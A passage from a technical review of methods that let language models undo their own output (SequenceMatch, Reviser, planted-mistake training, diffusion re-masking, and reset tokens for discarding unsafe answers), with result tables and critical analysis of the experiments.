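For ordinary prose, Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on openwebtext, a public collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. Their main measure was MAUVE, which scores how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human texts on a scale from 0 to 1. They also measured perplexity, for which lower is better, and how varied the word sequences were.

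| Model | MAUVE | n-gram entropy | Diversity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 4.57 ± 0.02 | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 6.99 ± 0.02 |
| MLE with contrastive sampling | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 4.43 ± 0.02 | 0.35 ± 0.03 | n/a |
| MLE with unlikelihood loss | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 4.57 ± 0.01 | 0.57 ± 0.01 | 7.10 ± 0.02 |
| MLE with backspace | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 4.59 ± 0.01 | 0.56 ± 0.01 | 7.02 ± 0.02 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 4.60 ± 0.01 | 0.56 ± 0.01 | 7.13 ± 0.03 |

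SequenceMatch has the best MAUVE score, but its lead over unlikelihood training is no larger than the error bar on either score. Unlikelihood training is an older method that needs no backspace. It lets the model generate text and then lowers the probability of word sequences the model repeats. Cundy and Ermon object that it relies on the rule of thumb that repetition is bad, which makes no sense for arithmetic. This is a fair objection about how widely the method applies, but it doesn't show that SequenceMatch is better on prose.

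The error bars come from two draws of 1,000 samples from each model. They reflect how much the score varies between draws from the same trained model but not how much it would vary between training runs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

SequenceMatch's perplexity is about 2% worse than MLE's, which is expected because MLE directly minimizes perplexity. Part of the gap may also come from backspace, since any probability the model assigns to deleting good text is unavailable for the correct next token. If this explained the whole gap, SequenceMatch would assign backspace a probability of about 2% per token on clean text, or about 20 mistaken backspaces per thousand tokens. The same calculation gives about 0.4% for MLE with backspace. These are rough upper limits, since other changes in the model also affect perplexity.

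MLE with backspace, which is the same method as cloning with backspace, had the same action and planted examples as SequenceMatch. It scored 0.84, against 0.85 for plain MLE, so on web text, adding a backspace without the new loss brought no gain. Planted random tokens are far less plausible than almost anything a seven-billion-parameter model would sample, so a model can learn to delete them perfectly and still rarely generate a token it would delete.

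The table includes no model trained with the new loss but without backspace, so it does not establish that the two work together. Such a model might also have scored 0.91, which would mean that backspace added nothing to the score.

The arithmetic results suggest that deletion contributes something on that task. With no planted mistakes, SequenceMatch had the new loss but no working backspace, and it did only slightly better than cloning. Adding random noise improved SequenceMatch further but did not help cloning, so data augmentation is an unlikely explanation. It remains unclear whether deletion helps on prose, and one more training run would have done much to settle the question.

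### Translation, multiplication and prime factors

The appendix adds three smaller tests, each at two noise levels. The translation test used random noise and English-French sentence pairs from books, with both sentences under 64 tokens. Multiplication and prime factorization used noise designed for the task. Translation scores are BLEU, and the other scores are the share of correct answers.

| Task | Noise level | MLE | Cloning with backspace | SequenceMatch |
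|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.02 | 31 ± 2 | 32 ± 2 | 37 ± 4 |
| English to French | 0.2 | 31 ± 2 | 34 ± 2 | 36 ± 4 |
| Multiplication | 0.02 | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.03 |
| Multiplication | 0.2 | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.04 |
| Prime factors | 0.02 | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.04 |
| Prime factors | 0.2 | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.06 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.04 |

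SequenceMatch scores higher than MLE in every row, which is some evidence in its favor. But the rows are not independent, since each task reuses the same MLE score across its rows, and most of the error bars overlap. The multiplication gain at the higher noise level is seven points, with an error of four points on each side. The factorization test provides almost no evidence. Every model scored below 1% after training on 5,000 examples, so Cundy and Ermon used 50,000 instead, but they concede that even then the test "may not be very informative".

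One example from the translation test shows the model deleting its own mistakes, which the scores don't show. Translating a sentence about a man who would go back to his desk, it wrote "Il call", deleted "call", and continued with "rentrait dans son". A few tokens later it wrote "bureaut", deleted the last token, and correctly finished the word as "bureau". The model made these errors itself, but they look rather like planted ones, since each is a single out-of-place token that it removed immediately. Cundy and Ermon expect that planting more realistic mistakes, such as wrong translations from another model, would improve the results.

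### What the model did with planted mistakes

Cundy and Ermon also tested directly whether the model could detect mistakes, by putting some into the text it had to continue. For arithmetic, they took the first four test questions, added random digits to the start of each solution, and had the best SequenceMatch model continue from there.

The model deleted the planted wrong digits at the start of the answer in all four cases. According to the caption, it then reached the correct answer in three, but only two of the printed answers match the solutions. For 4354 + 33 in base 8, the model gave 4417 instead of 4407. In a base-2 problem with a 17-digit answer, it got several of the last digits wrong. It made these errors after deleting the planted digits, and it did not correct them.

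In the fourth example, as printed, the model wrote a correct 1, deleted it, and wrote 1 again. This false undo wasted two steps but did no other harm.

These prompts go slightly beyond the training examples because some contained several planted digits in a row, while the training scheme plants one wrong token at a time. The digits were the same type as the digit noise in training and appeared in the same place.

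For web text, Cundy and Ermon replaced the last token of each prompt with a random token from the dataset and printed the first few results without selecting them. In one, a prompt describing an ice cream sandwich with "a drizzled sauce" ends in a Cyrillic token. The model deleted that token and continued with "and fresh topping or two". It deleted the random token immediately in all but one of the printed cases.

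The exception was an article on Hillary Clinton's narrow lead in the 2016 Missouri primary. The altered prompt ended with "A recount is not automatic, operations". The model kept the random token, "operations", and continued with "manager Michael McLaughlin said." Cundy and Ermon remark that the token made sense here. Keeping it was also right by the standard of their objective, because such text is common in news articles and so was not out of distribution.

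But the planted word led the model to attribute a statement to a named official who did not appear in the original sentence. SequenceMatch trains a model to delete text that looks unlike human writing, so it gives the model no direct reason to delete a plausible falsehood, which looks like human writing.

### What the training costs

On texts of 1,024 tokens, a SequenceMatch training step takes more than five times as long as an MLE step. Cundy and Ermon report averages of 8.1 for SequenceMatch and 1.5 for MLE (the tables give no unit, but it is presumably seconds). In their conclusion, they describe their masking scheme as a way to train with backspace at "small overhead vs MLE". The masking scheme may well add little overhead, but the full method adds much more.

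The difference has two sources. The training step takes 5.3 instead of 1.5, because the program must also process the generated text and because the irregular masks rule out fast software written for ordinary left-to-right text. Generating a batch takes another 50, or about 3 per step when spread over 16 steps. Cundy and Ermon suggest moving generation to separate graphics cards, but did not have time to build this. It would remove the wait but require extra hardware, and a step would still take about three and a half times as long as with MLE.

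On arithmetic, where the texts are short, SequenceMatch's training time per step is much closer to MLE's. A SequenceMatch step takes about 2.2, and an MLE step takes 1.2 or 1.5, depending on the column of the table. The two MLE figures should agree, since MLE has no generation time to add.

Using five times the resources is tolerable for a short fine-tuning run, but it would be very hard to justify for a gain of 0.02 in MAUVE over unlikelihood training.

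### Successors that kept the loss or the deletion

Later work has tended to adopt either SequenceMatch's loss or its backspace action, but not both. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by a group at Google DeepMind, used a close relative of the loss without a backspace. It is not a replication, because it also used different models (T5 and PaLM 2) and trained all their weights. However, it helps fill the gap in the web-text table by showing what a similar loss does alone.

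On a large English-to-German translation dataset, plain MLE scored 32.3 BLEU. Adding the penalty, without any text written by the model, raised the score to between 33.7 and 35.7, depending on the penalty's weight. Mixing in 10% generated text made no clear difference, with scores between 34.2 and 34.8. On grade-school math problems, generated text likewise improved accuracy very little, although it made the answers more varied. Some of SequenceMatch's advantage over MLE could therefore come from the penalty alone, without backspace or the model's own samples.

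Dropping the samples also makes training much faster. For the smallest T5 model, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for MLE, and generating a batch would have added 443 milliseconds.

The DeepMind group suggest that generated text helped so little because a model that can only append tokens can never return to the state it was in before a mistake, so it has no recovery to learn. They tested this in a toy problem where an agent has to cross a row of states and its chosen move goes wrong 10% of the time, though the demonstrations contained no mistakes. When the agent could step back after an error, learning from its own attempts raised the success rate by over 11% compared with learning from the demonstrations alone. When it couldn't, the difference was much smaller and within the margin of error. They call adding recovery actions to language models "a fruitful direction" and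 cite SequenceMatch as the example.

The toy agent learned to recover without ever seeing a recovery, but SequenceMatch apparently failed to do this on arithmetic without planted mistakes. Recovery is much easier to learn in the toy problem because the agent has only two moves in each state along the row, so it will soon happen to try the one that takes it back.

Other work in this line also omits backspace. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the same IQ-Learn method to recover a reward for each token from example answers, but its model can only append tokens. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) formulates occupancy matching with next tokens as the actions, then proposes matching features of whole responses instead.

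Later work trains deletion by simpler means. *Non-Monotonic Autoregressive Sequence Model*, presented at ICML in 2026, uses an erase token that removes the previous token, as backspace does. The mistakes in its training examples are the model's own deviations from a reference text, which addresses the weakness of random noise. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on these examples, with the errors visible as context but excluded from the loss. Reinforcement learning then rewards deletions that lead to a successful correction and penalizes those that do not.

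*Reviser* (2026) gives the model a cursor it can move through the text, along with insert and delete actions. It plants mistakes in the training text much as SequenceMatch does, with a wrong token at 5% of positions, but takes each wrong token from within four positions in the same text, so the error is at least on topic. *Reviser* also leaves the wrong token out of the loss and follows this training with 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

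*Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) uses a sampling program that revisits a window of recent tokens and may replace some of them, whether or not the model's output signals a mistake. With an eight-billion-parameter model, this raised scores on reasoning and coding benchmarks by about 10% in relative terms.

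## Learning to delete from planted mistakes

A model can also learn to delete by training on text with planted mistakes, each followed by an undo action. This uses ordinary next-token training and doesn't need SequenceMatch's loss. Experimenters have to decide what kind of mistake to plant and how much text each undo should remove.

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) plants false starts in the solutions to math problems. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) plants wrong steps in a number puzzle, and *Reviser* plants single wrong tokens in web text. *BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains an error detector for a diffusion language model, which can blank out any token of its text and refill it.

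| Method | Mistakes in training | Unit undone | What happens to the wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Ermon | random tokens or digits | one token | disappears from the model's input |
| Ye and colleagues | steps the model cannot work out yet | the start of one step | stays in the input, followed by a retraction token |
| Yang and colleagues | useless, miscalculated or illegal steps | one step | a search program cuts it off |
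| *Reviser* | tokens from up to four positions away | one token | disappears from the text, but the model still sees that it typed and deleted it |
| Liu and colleagues | the model's own wrong guesses | any token | turns back into a blank |

The last column matters for the second attempt because a model that still sees its failed attempt can learn to avoid repeating it. Ye and colleagues' retraction token leaves the failed attempt visible, so it is closer to writing "no, wait" than to pressing a delete key.

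### False starts in math problems

Ye and colleagues used computer-generated problems from *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024), an earlier paper in the same series. The problems resemble grade-school word problems about, say, the number of backpacks in a school's film studios. To keep the arithmetic easy, all numbers are remainders after division by 23, so 17 + 13 is 7. The hard part is ordering the steps, because many quantities depend on others that the solver has to work out first.

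Each sentence of a solution starts by naming the quantity it will compute. A quantity is ready once the solution has computed everything it depends on. The most common mistake is to name a quantity that is not ready, which makes the rest of the sentence go wrong.

Ye and colleagues planted this mistake. At the start of each sentence, with probability p, they inserted an opening that names a random quantity that is not ready, followed by the retraction token. After each insertion they drew again, so a sentence can have several false starts in a row. At p = 0.5, the highest rate they tried, each sentence has one false start on average.

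They trained models the size of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model with a little over 100 million parameters, from scratch on only these problems. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so training data with more planted mistakes contained fewer problems. Medium problems needed at most 15 operations in training and up to 23 in the tests, and hard problems needed at most 21 in training and up to 32 in the tests. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right. The table gives accuracy in percent. The two middle columns are for problems that state the facts before the question.

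| Planted error rate | Medium, 23 operations | Hard, 32 operations | Average of all tests | Average with errors left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 84.0 | 91.8 | n/a |
| 0.05 | 83.9 | 86.9 | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| 0.1 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 91.7 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| 0.4 | 90.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | n/a |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

Each figure is the best result across two training runs and two ways of generating, measured on 4,096 problems. Choosing the best result inflates every figure a little, but this effect is far too small to explain the gains on the longest problems.

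The trained models rarely retracted anything. At p = 0.2, they used the retraction token fewer than 0.3 times per correctly solved problem. That rate could account for the 14 extra correct answers per hundred on the medium problems, but the counts don't show how many of those answers depended on a retraction. Learning to recognize false starts may also have made the models better at choosing a ready quantity the first time. They retracted more often in solutions that ended up wrong.

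### Leaving the planted mistake out of the loss

Next-token training on a planted mistake can teach the model to make the mistake as well as to delete it. SequenceMatch avoids this by keeping the correct token as the label. Another way is to mask the loss on the wrong tokens. They stay in the input because the model needs to see them to learn to delete them, but training no longer raises their probability.

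*Reviser* plants errors at 5% of positions, and the trained model deletes only about half (52%) of errors of this kind. A model that made these errors at the training rate and deleted 52% of them would leave about 24 extra wrong tokens in every thousand. *Reviser* and Yang and colleagues therefore mask the planted error.

Ye and colleagues tried training with and without masking and concluded that masking is unnecessary. The averages in the table differ by at most 0.2 points. They explain this with an example in which two quantities are ready and eight are not. At p = 0.5, an unmasked model should give each ready quantity a probability of 25% and each of the others about 6%, so a program that picks the most probable option will never start with a quantity that isn't ready.

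This explanation depends on how the model picks tokens. Ye and colleagues used either greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or a small beam search, which keeps several of the most probable candidate texts. A model that sampled from the full probabilities would begin a wrong step half the time and have to retract it. Even with greedy decoding or beam search, the unmasked models at p = 0.5 made two to four retractions per problem, and masking reduced the number.

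Masking should matter more for *Reviser*, because it generates by sampling. After a short training run with masking, its texts had a perplexity of 25.6 under GPT-2, compared with 28.5 without masking. But an exact rerun of the masked version scored 27.5, so most of the gap could be noise. Masking did not change how often the model deleted planted tokens.

### Detecting a mistake and finding a better step

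Ye and colleagues also examined models trained only on correct solutions. They used a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal state as input, to predict whether the quantity the model had just named was ready. The probe was right 99% of the time across all quantities, but it detected the mistake only about 60% of the time on the first wrong quantity in the model's own failed solutions.

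The gap between 99% and 60% matters for any method that trains on planted mistakes. A randomly chosen quantity that is not ready is much like a planted mistake, and it can nearly always be detected from the network's internal state. But the model tends to make its own mistakes where that state wrongly marks a quantity as ready, so they are hard to detect from the same state. Part 2.1 also concluded that many of the mistakes are systematic rather than a result of random sampling. A probe detected some of them before the model had written its first step.

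Ye and colleagues then used the probe to trigger deletions. Whenever it flagged a step, the program cut the solution back to the previous sentence and sampled again, up to ten times per solution. On medium problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, while training with planted false starts raised it to about 95%. Replacing the probe with a perfect detector worked much better, so undetected mistakes were a large part of the problem.

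Yang and colleagues trained the model itself to detect mistakes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters on 500,000 examples from Countdown, a game in which the player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Half of the examples were correct solutions. The other half consisted of the beginning of a correct solution, then a wrong step, and finally a backtrack token. Of the wrong steps, 20% were legal moves that did not lead to the target, 40% contained a false equation, and 40% used a number that was not available.

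The examples stop at the backtrack token, so they never show the model what to do next. A search program handles that step instead. It samples N continuations and keeps those without the backtrack token as candidates. From those with the token, it picks about √N, removes the last step of each, and samples again. It repeats this b times, then returns the candidate with the highest average probability per token under the model. The table gives accuracy in percent on new puzzles whose target numbers had appeared in training.

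| Training data and decoding | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions, greedy | 28.6 | 34.0 |
| Correct solutions, beam search | 31.7 | 35.8 |
| Best of 8 answers, chosen by a reward model | 41.3 | 47.8 |
| Backtracking data, greedy | 28.9 | 27.6 |
| Backtracking data, N = 32, no rollback (b = 0) | 70.7 | 60.2 |
| Backtracking data, N = 32, one rollback (b = 1) | 73.5 | 64.1 |

Yang and colleagues report a gain of over 40%, which is the percentage-point difference between the first and last rows for the smaller model. Almost all of that gain appears at b = 0, when the program discards flagged attempts without going back to repair any. Rolling back adds three or four points in this table. In a further test of the smaller model, with N = 16 and two or three times as much backtracking data as correct solutions, rolling back lowered accuracy by about two points.

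So the backtrack token mostly works as a filter on many samples. The greedy decoding results support this: with the same training data but only one pass, the smaller model did no better than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the larger one did worse. The table doesn't include the ordinary model with 32 samples and the same selection rule, which would be a useful control. Beam search is a rough substitute, and its low score suggests that the backtrack token does contribute.

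Rollbacks beyond the first hardly helped because the new attempts became less varied, as one would expect when the model samples again from nearly the same probabilities. Yang and colleagues also found that miscalculations became more common as the search widened. The model would change the result of the last equation to match the target, even though false equations were among the mistakes it had learned to flag.

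Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions that the search found. After one round, greedy accuracy rose by about 40 points, close to the search's accuracy, and after three rounds it was higher than the search's. By then the model no longer needed to backtrack to do well on this puzzle. They acknowledge that they tested no other task.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning

Most developers would want to add an undo action to a model they already have. To test this, Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it on solutions with mistakes planted at a rate of 0.2. They used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, and varied the rank, which sets their size.

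The results were poor. Without masking, average accuracy was 85.2% at the lowest rank, well below the original model's 91.8%, and never rose above 92.1%. Masking helped here, raising the lowest-rank result to 90.5% and the best to 92.9%, but pretraining on the same kind of data gave 96.2%. Fine-tuning all the weights reached 96.9%, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining.

Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting errors is a different skill from detecting them. Their detection probe needed only tiny changes to the model, but they conjecture that correction requires the model to revise its internal computation and find another step. They "strongly discourage" using fine-tuning to teach correction.

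That advice may be too general. Their LoRA runs changed only the embedding matrix and some of the attention weights, in a small model trained only on these problems. SequenceMatch also trained added matrices, but its model learned to delete planted tokens. Deleting an out-of-place token and sampling again is easier than finding the right next step in a long calculation.

### Which mistakes to plant

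Ye and colleagues could plant steps that were certain to be mistakes because a program generated their problems and tracked which quantities were ready to compute. Real math texts have no such record, so the researchers tried an easier method, which inserts the opening of a later step from the same solution as a false start. Some of these false starts are not errors, because the later step may already be possible at that point.

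At low rates the substitute worked nearly as well as the perfect data, with an average accuracy of 95.5% at a rate of 0.1. But at 0.5 its accuracy fell to 74.6%, far below that of the model that had seen no mistakes. The false errors probably caused the drop, because each one trains the model to retract a correct step. Planting more mistakes helps only if the planted steps are actually wrong. A second substitute drew on every quantity in the problem that the solution had not yet used, including irrelevant ones. It helped less at low rates, with accuracy peaking at 93.5%, but accuracy fell only to 88.9% at 0.5.

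*Reviser* shows in the most detail what a model learns from one kind of planted error. Its network, with 100 or 300 million parameters, reads a list of its own past actions and chooses the next: insert a token, move the cursor, delete the token to its left, or stop. Each move covers a power of two, from 1 to 512 tokens. A separate program carries out the actions and stores the text. Each new action goes at the end of the list, so the model can edit the middle of the text without the recomputation that limits SequenceMatch to edits at the end. This requires extra actions, about 1.2 to 1.5 for every token that remains in the text.

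*Reviser* tests deletion by inserting a token into each of 400 partial texts, as if the model had just typed it, and measuring the probability that the next action is a deletion. The 300M column is for a model that was also trained with reinforcement learning, which barely affected these figures.

| Token just typed | 100M model | 300M model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the token before it | 0.85 | 0.86 |
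| Token from within four positions, as in training | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Random token | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Plausible substitute sampled from GPT-2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Correct token | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Across all the models trained to delete, the figure for repeats is 0.85 to 0.87. For correct tokens, it is about 0.04 in texts written out of order, like those in training, and 0.01 to 0.02 in text written from left to right.

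The model deletes random tokens much less often than nearby ones, even though a random token is usually a worse error. Whether it deletes an error depends on how closely the error resembles those in training, and largely on repetition. It deletes a nearby token about 80% of the time if the same token also occurs among the four to its left, and about 30% of the time otherwise.

The model hardly ever deletes plausible substitutes. This is partly appropriate, because GPT-2 rated 46% of them more likely than the original token. But even when GPT-2 gave the substitute a probability below 1%, the model deleted it only 7 to 9% of the time.

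The errors planted in training affected which errors a model learned to delete. A model whose wrong tokens were sampled from the training text in proportion to their frequency deleted random tokens 43% of the time but repeats only 15% of the time. A model trained on GPT-2's guesses deleted both about 10% of the time. It may still have learned to catch plausible errors, but this test did not include GPT-2's guesses.

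### The model's own mistakes in BackPlay

Diffusion language models allow a cleaner comparison between random errors and a model's own errors. Such a model starts from a row of masks, or blanks, and fills in some of them at each step, using the visible text on both sides. Filling in several at once saves time, but the model chooses those tokens independently, so they may not fit together. Re-masking turns a doubtful token back into a blank for the model to fill in later. It works at any position because the model reprocesses the whole text at each step.

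Liu and colleagues froze the language model and trained a small network on top of it to estimate whether each visible token is correct. Every few steps, the program re-masks the tokens with the highest error scores, if those scores exceed a threshold. It then exempts these positions from re-masking for a while, because otherwise the model might keep filling in the same token and the network might keep rejecting it.

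The detector needs wrong tokens to learn from. RemeDi, an earlier method, draws them at random from the vocabulary. PRISM, another, uses the model's own predictions, but the model changes while the detector is learning. Liu and colleagues take their errors from the frozen model that will actually be in use. They let it guess tokens when little of the text is visible, then place those guesses in a fuller version of the text. A guess that was reasonable at the time may now contradict its surroundings, and the detector can learn to notice this. (It counts any departure from the reference text as an error, including an acceptable synonym.)

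In the key experiment, Liu and colleagues changed only the source of the errors. They used LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Tokens filled in per step | No re-masking | Detector trained on random errors | Re-masking at random | Detector trained on the model's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
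| 2 | 70.3 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 74.3 |
| 4 | 56.2 | 58.4 | 63.1 | 67.5 |

At four tokens per step, training on the model's own errors gained 11 points, compared with two for training on random errors. Re-masking tokens at random did better than the detector trained on random errors, probably because that detector almost never flagged a token. The model needed 40.5 passes per answer with it, close to the 39.8 needed without any re-masking. It needed 50.4 with the detector trained on its own errors and 58.7 with random re-masking. A lower threshold might have helped the random-error detector, but Liu and colleagues kept the threshold fixed.

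SequenceMatch's web-text experiment fits this pattern, since cloning with backspace on random tokens brought no gain there.

### Whether deletion improved the writing

*Reviser* also reports what its models delete when no mistakes are planted. They make about 3 deletions per 100 new tokens, which is roughly the rate at which they delete correct tokens in the planted test, so the number of deletions is no evidence that they are catching mistakes. More than nine in ten texts contain at least one deletion, and all but 15 of the 68,526 deletions removed the token typed just before.

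The deleted tokens are better evidence. Their median probability under GPT-2 was 0.002, compared with 0.085 for the tokens that stayed, and the replacement was more probable than the deleted token in 68 to 71% of cases. But *Reviser* points out that almost any new token will look better than a very improbable one. The final texts were no less repetitive, even though repeats are the mistakes the models detect best.

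*Reviser* tested whether readers would notice the effect of deletion training by using three language models as judges: Skywork-Critic (an eight-billion-parameter model built for judging), OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. They compared its texts with those of an ordinary autoregressive model of the same size, cut to the same length. Adding deletion to the training of the 100M model changed its share of Skywork-Critic's preferences from 52.3% to 53.0%, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. Its share went from 24% to 22% with Codex and from 18% to 19% with Claude, with margins of four to five points. Deletion training made no detectable difference, and Codex and Claude clearly preferred the ordinary model with or without it.

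Much of that preference comes from *Reviser* writing out of order. In shorter training runs, the judges strongly favored versions that moved the cursor less. The version they rated highest wrote strictly from left to right and could delete, which makes it the closest to SequenceMatch. It won about 81% of comparisons with the standard out-of-order version, while a left-to-right version without deletion won about 75%. The difference between these two win rates is within the variation between repeated runs.

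Deletion was more useful for editing existing drafts. *Reviser* trained a separate version to correct a given text with cursor actions, and compared it with an autoregressive model that rewrites the whole text. On CoEdIT, a benchmark of short edits, the cursor version scored 7.2 points higher at 100M parameters and 4.5 higher at 300M, in a third of the steps. Much of its advantage came from leaving good text unchanged. The rewriting model was better at correcting grammar.

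## Discarding an unsafe answer with a reset token

A written correction does little good once a model has given dangerous instructions. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (ICLR 2025), Zhang, Chi and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University trained models to abandon an unsafe answer partway through and start again. The abandoned text is hidden from the user.

Developers mostly try to prevent unsafe answers by training the model to refuse harmful requests from the first word. Zhang and colleagues argue that this training can't cover every case, because harmful requests can take practically unlimited forms and the training data includes few of them. They suggest that an unsafe answer may be easier for a model to recognize once it is partly written than to predict from the request alone.

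Section 4 gave reasons to doubt that models can detect their own mistakes, at least in math, but Zhang and colleagues expect unsafe text to be easier to recognize than false claims or faulty reasoning. The second attempt is also easier, because a model that has dropped an unsafe answer usually only has to refuse, while Ye and colleagues' models had to find the right next step in a calculation.

### One reset instead of many backspaces

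The method adds a reset token to the model's vocabulary. If the model produces this token while answering, it then writes a new answer. When the model has finished, the program that serves it deletes any reset token and everything before it, and returns the rest to the user. If there are several resets, which is rare, the program keeps only the text after the last one.

Unlike a run of backspaces, a reset leaves the abandoned text in the model's context, where it affects the probabilities of the new answer. Zhang and colleagues say that keeping the failed attempt in context can help the model write a safer answer. It could also make the new answer less safe, since models tend to continue in the manner of the preceding text. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with a version that clears the context.

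They chose a single reset mainly because they doubt that backspacing, which turns text generation into the decision process of Section 2, fits the usual methods for training chatbots. With a reset token, the whole output, including the abandoned text, is still an ordinary string of tokens. Standard software for supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization can train on it without modification, whereas SequenceMatch needed special masks, copied tokens and its own loss.

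They also found that answers after a reset were almost always safe, so they saw little need for a second reset. A model that detects a problem late can also discard its answer with a single reset instead of the long run of backspaces described in Section 2.

### Supervised training on unsafe openings

The safety data came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to select pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. This removed about 90% of the pairs and left 1,367. To keep the models helpful, they added 12,260 pairs of ordinary answers from the OpenAssistant dataset. An earlier trial with equal amounts of safety and general data made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer.

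This method takes its example mistakes from the unsafe answers that ordinary fine-tuning discards. The training program cuts an unsafe answer at a random point and uses Llama Guard 2 to check whether the part before the cut is already unsafe. If not, it tries another cut. The aim is an opening that contains a clear sign of danger but isn't much longer than necessary, although the procedure accepts any flagged opening, not only the shortest.

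One of their examples is a request for a place to hide cocaine at work. The unsafe answer begins "Maybe try hiding", and the training example continues with the reset token and a refusal. Write x for the request, u for the unsafe opening, R for the reset token and y⁺ for the safe answer. The loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(R\,y^+ \mid x\,u)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y^+ \mid x)\big]$$

The first term trains the model to reset after an unsafe opening and then answer safely. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on the safe answer. The unsafe opening u appears only to the right of the bar, as text the model conditions on, so the loss excludes it, just as *Reviser*'s loss excludes planted errors.

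### Preference pairs for and against resetting

The next phase uses direct preference optimization (DPO) with two types of pair. In the first, which encourages resets, the preferred text is an unsafe opening, a reset token, and a safe answer, and the rejected text is the complete unsafe answer. In the second, which discourages needless resets, the preferred text is the complete safe answer, and the rejected text is a safe opening, a reset token, and the unsafe answer.

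At first sight the pair that encourages resets looks risky, because the preferred text contains unsafe material. The formula for DPO removes the worry. As *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes it out, DPO adds up, token by token, how far training has moved the log-probability of an answer away from that of the frozen starting model. Let A(s|c) be this sum for a stretch of text s that follows the context c. The loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1+e^(−m)) and m is the margin between the two answers:

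$$m = \beta\,\big[A(\text{preferred} \mid x) - A(\text{rejected} \mid x)\big]$$

The constant β controls how strongly a given change in probability affects the margin. Now split the unsafe answer into its opening u and the remainder v. The preferred text is u, R, y⁺ and the rejected text is u, v, so

$$m = \beta\,\big[A(u \mid x) + A(R\,y^+ \mid x\,u) - A(u \mid x) - A(v \mid x\,u)\big] = \beta\,\big[A(R\,y^+ \mid x\,u) - A(v \mid x\,u)\big]$$

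The opening cancels because both texts contain the same tokens in the same context, so it doesn't need to be masked. *TAB-PO* (2026) notes that, in general, tokens before the first difference between two answers contribute nothing to the DPO update. From the first difference onward, training on the pair makes the reset token and the refusal more likely and the rest of the unsafe answer less likely.

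The cancellation also means that this pair doesn't directly discourage the model from starting an unsafe answer. The pair against needless resets doesn't either, since its two texts share a safe opening. The baseline models, by contrast, learned from ordinary pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer that differ from the first word. If the safety data for DPO consisted only of the two reset pairs, as Zhang and colleagues' description suggests, then DPO taught the model how to react to an unsafe opening, and any ability to avoid one came from the supervised phase and from generalization.

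The pair against needless resets has a weakness that the same algebra brings out. Write w for the safe opening, z for the rest of the safe answer and y⁻ for the unsafe answer:

$$m = \beta\,\big[A(z \mid x\,w) - A(R \mid x\,w) - A(y^- \mid x\,w\,R)\big]$$

Training can increase this margin by making a reset less likely after a safe opening, which is the purpose of the pair, or by making the unsafe answer less likely after a reset. The second effect can be much larger because the unsafe answer has many tokens and the reset has only one. Suppose the unsafe answer has 100 tokens, β is 0.1, and training lowers each token's log-probability by 0.5. The margin is then 5 even if nothing else has changed. The gradient on every token is proportional to σ(−m), which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067, so the reset token now receives little gradient. The model can therefore reach a large margin on this pair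 while still resetting after safe openings, provided that it writes something safe afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues mention a pair that would target the problem more directly. Its rejected text also ends with a safe answer, so the main fault is the needless reset. They left this pair out for simplicity.

### Unsafe answers before and after training

The researchers trained the base versions of two small models from 2024, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. Base versions have had no safety training, and the makers' safety training would have obscured the effect of the method. Each baseline model was trained on the same data without resets. For both baseline and reset models, the researchers tried a range of training settings and kept the version that was safest on a separate set of prompts.

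The safety test used 1,033 harmful requests from four public collections. The models answered with greedy decoding, and Llama Guard 2 judged whether each final answer was safe. MT-Bench, a set of conversations that test writing, math and other skills, measured helpfulness with scores up to 10.

| Model | Training | Unsafe answers | Reset rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Baseline, supervised | 10.6% | n/a | 5.05 |
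| Gemma-2-2B | Reset, supervised | 9.0% | 2.4% | 4.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Baseline, supervised and DPO | 10.8% | n/a | 5.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Reset, supervised and DPO | 6.1% | 60.6% | 4.96 |
| Llama-3-8B | Baseline, supervised | 5.3% | n/a | 6.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | Reset, supervised | 4.8% | 0.2% | 6.82 |
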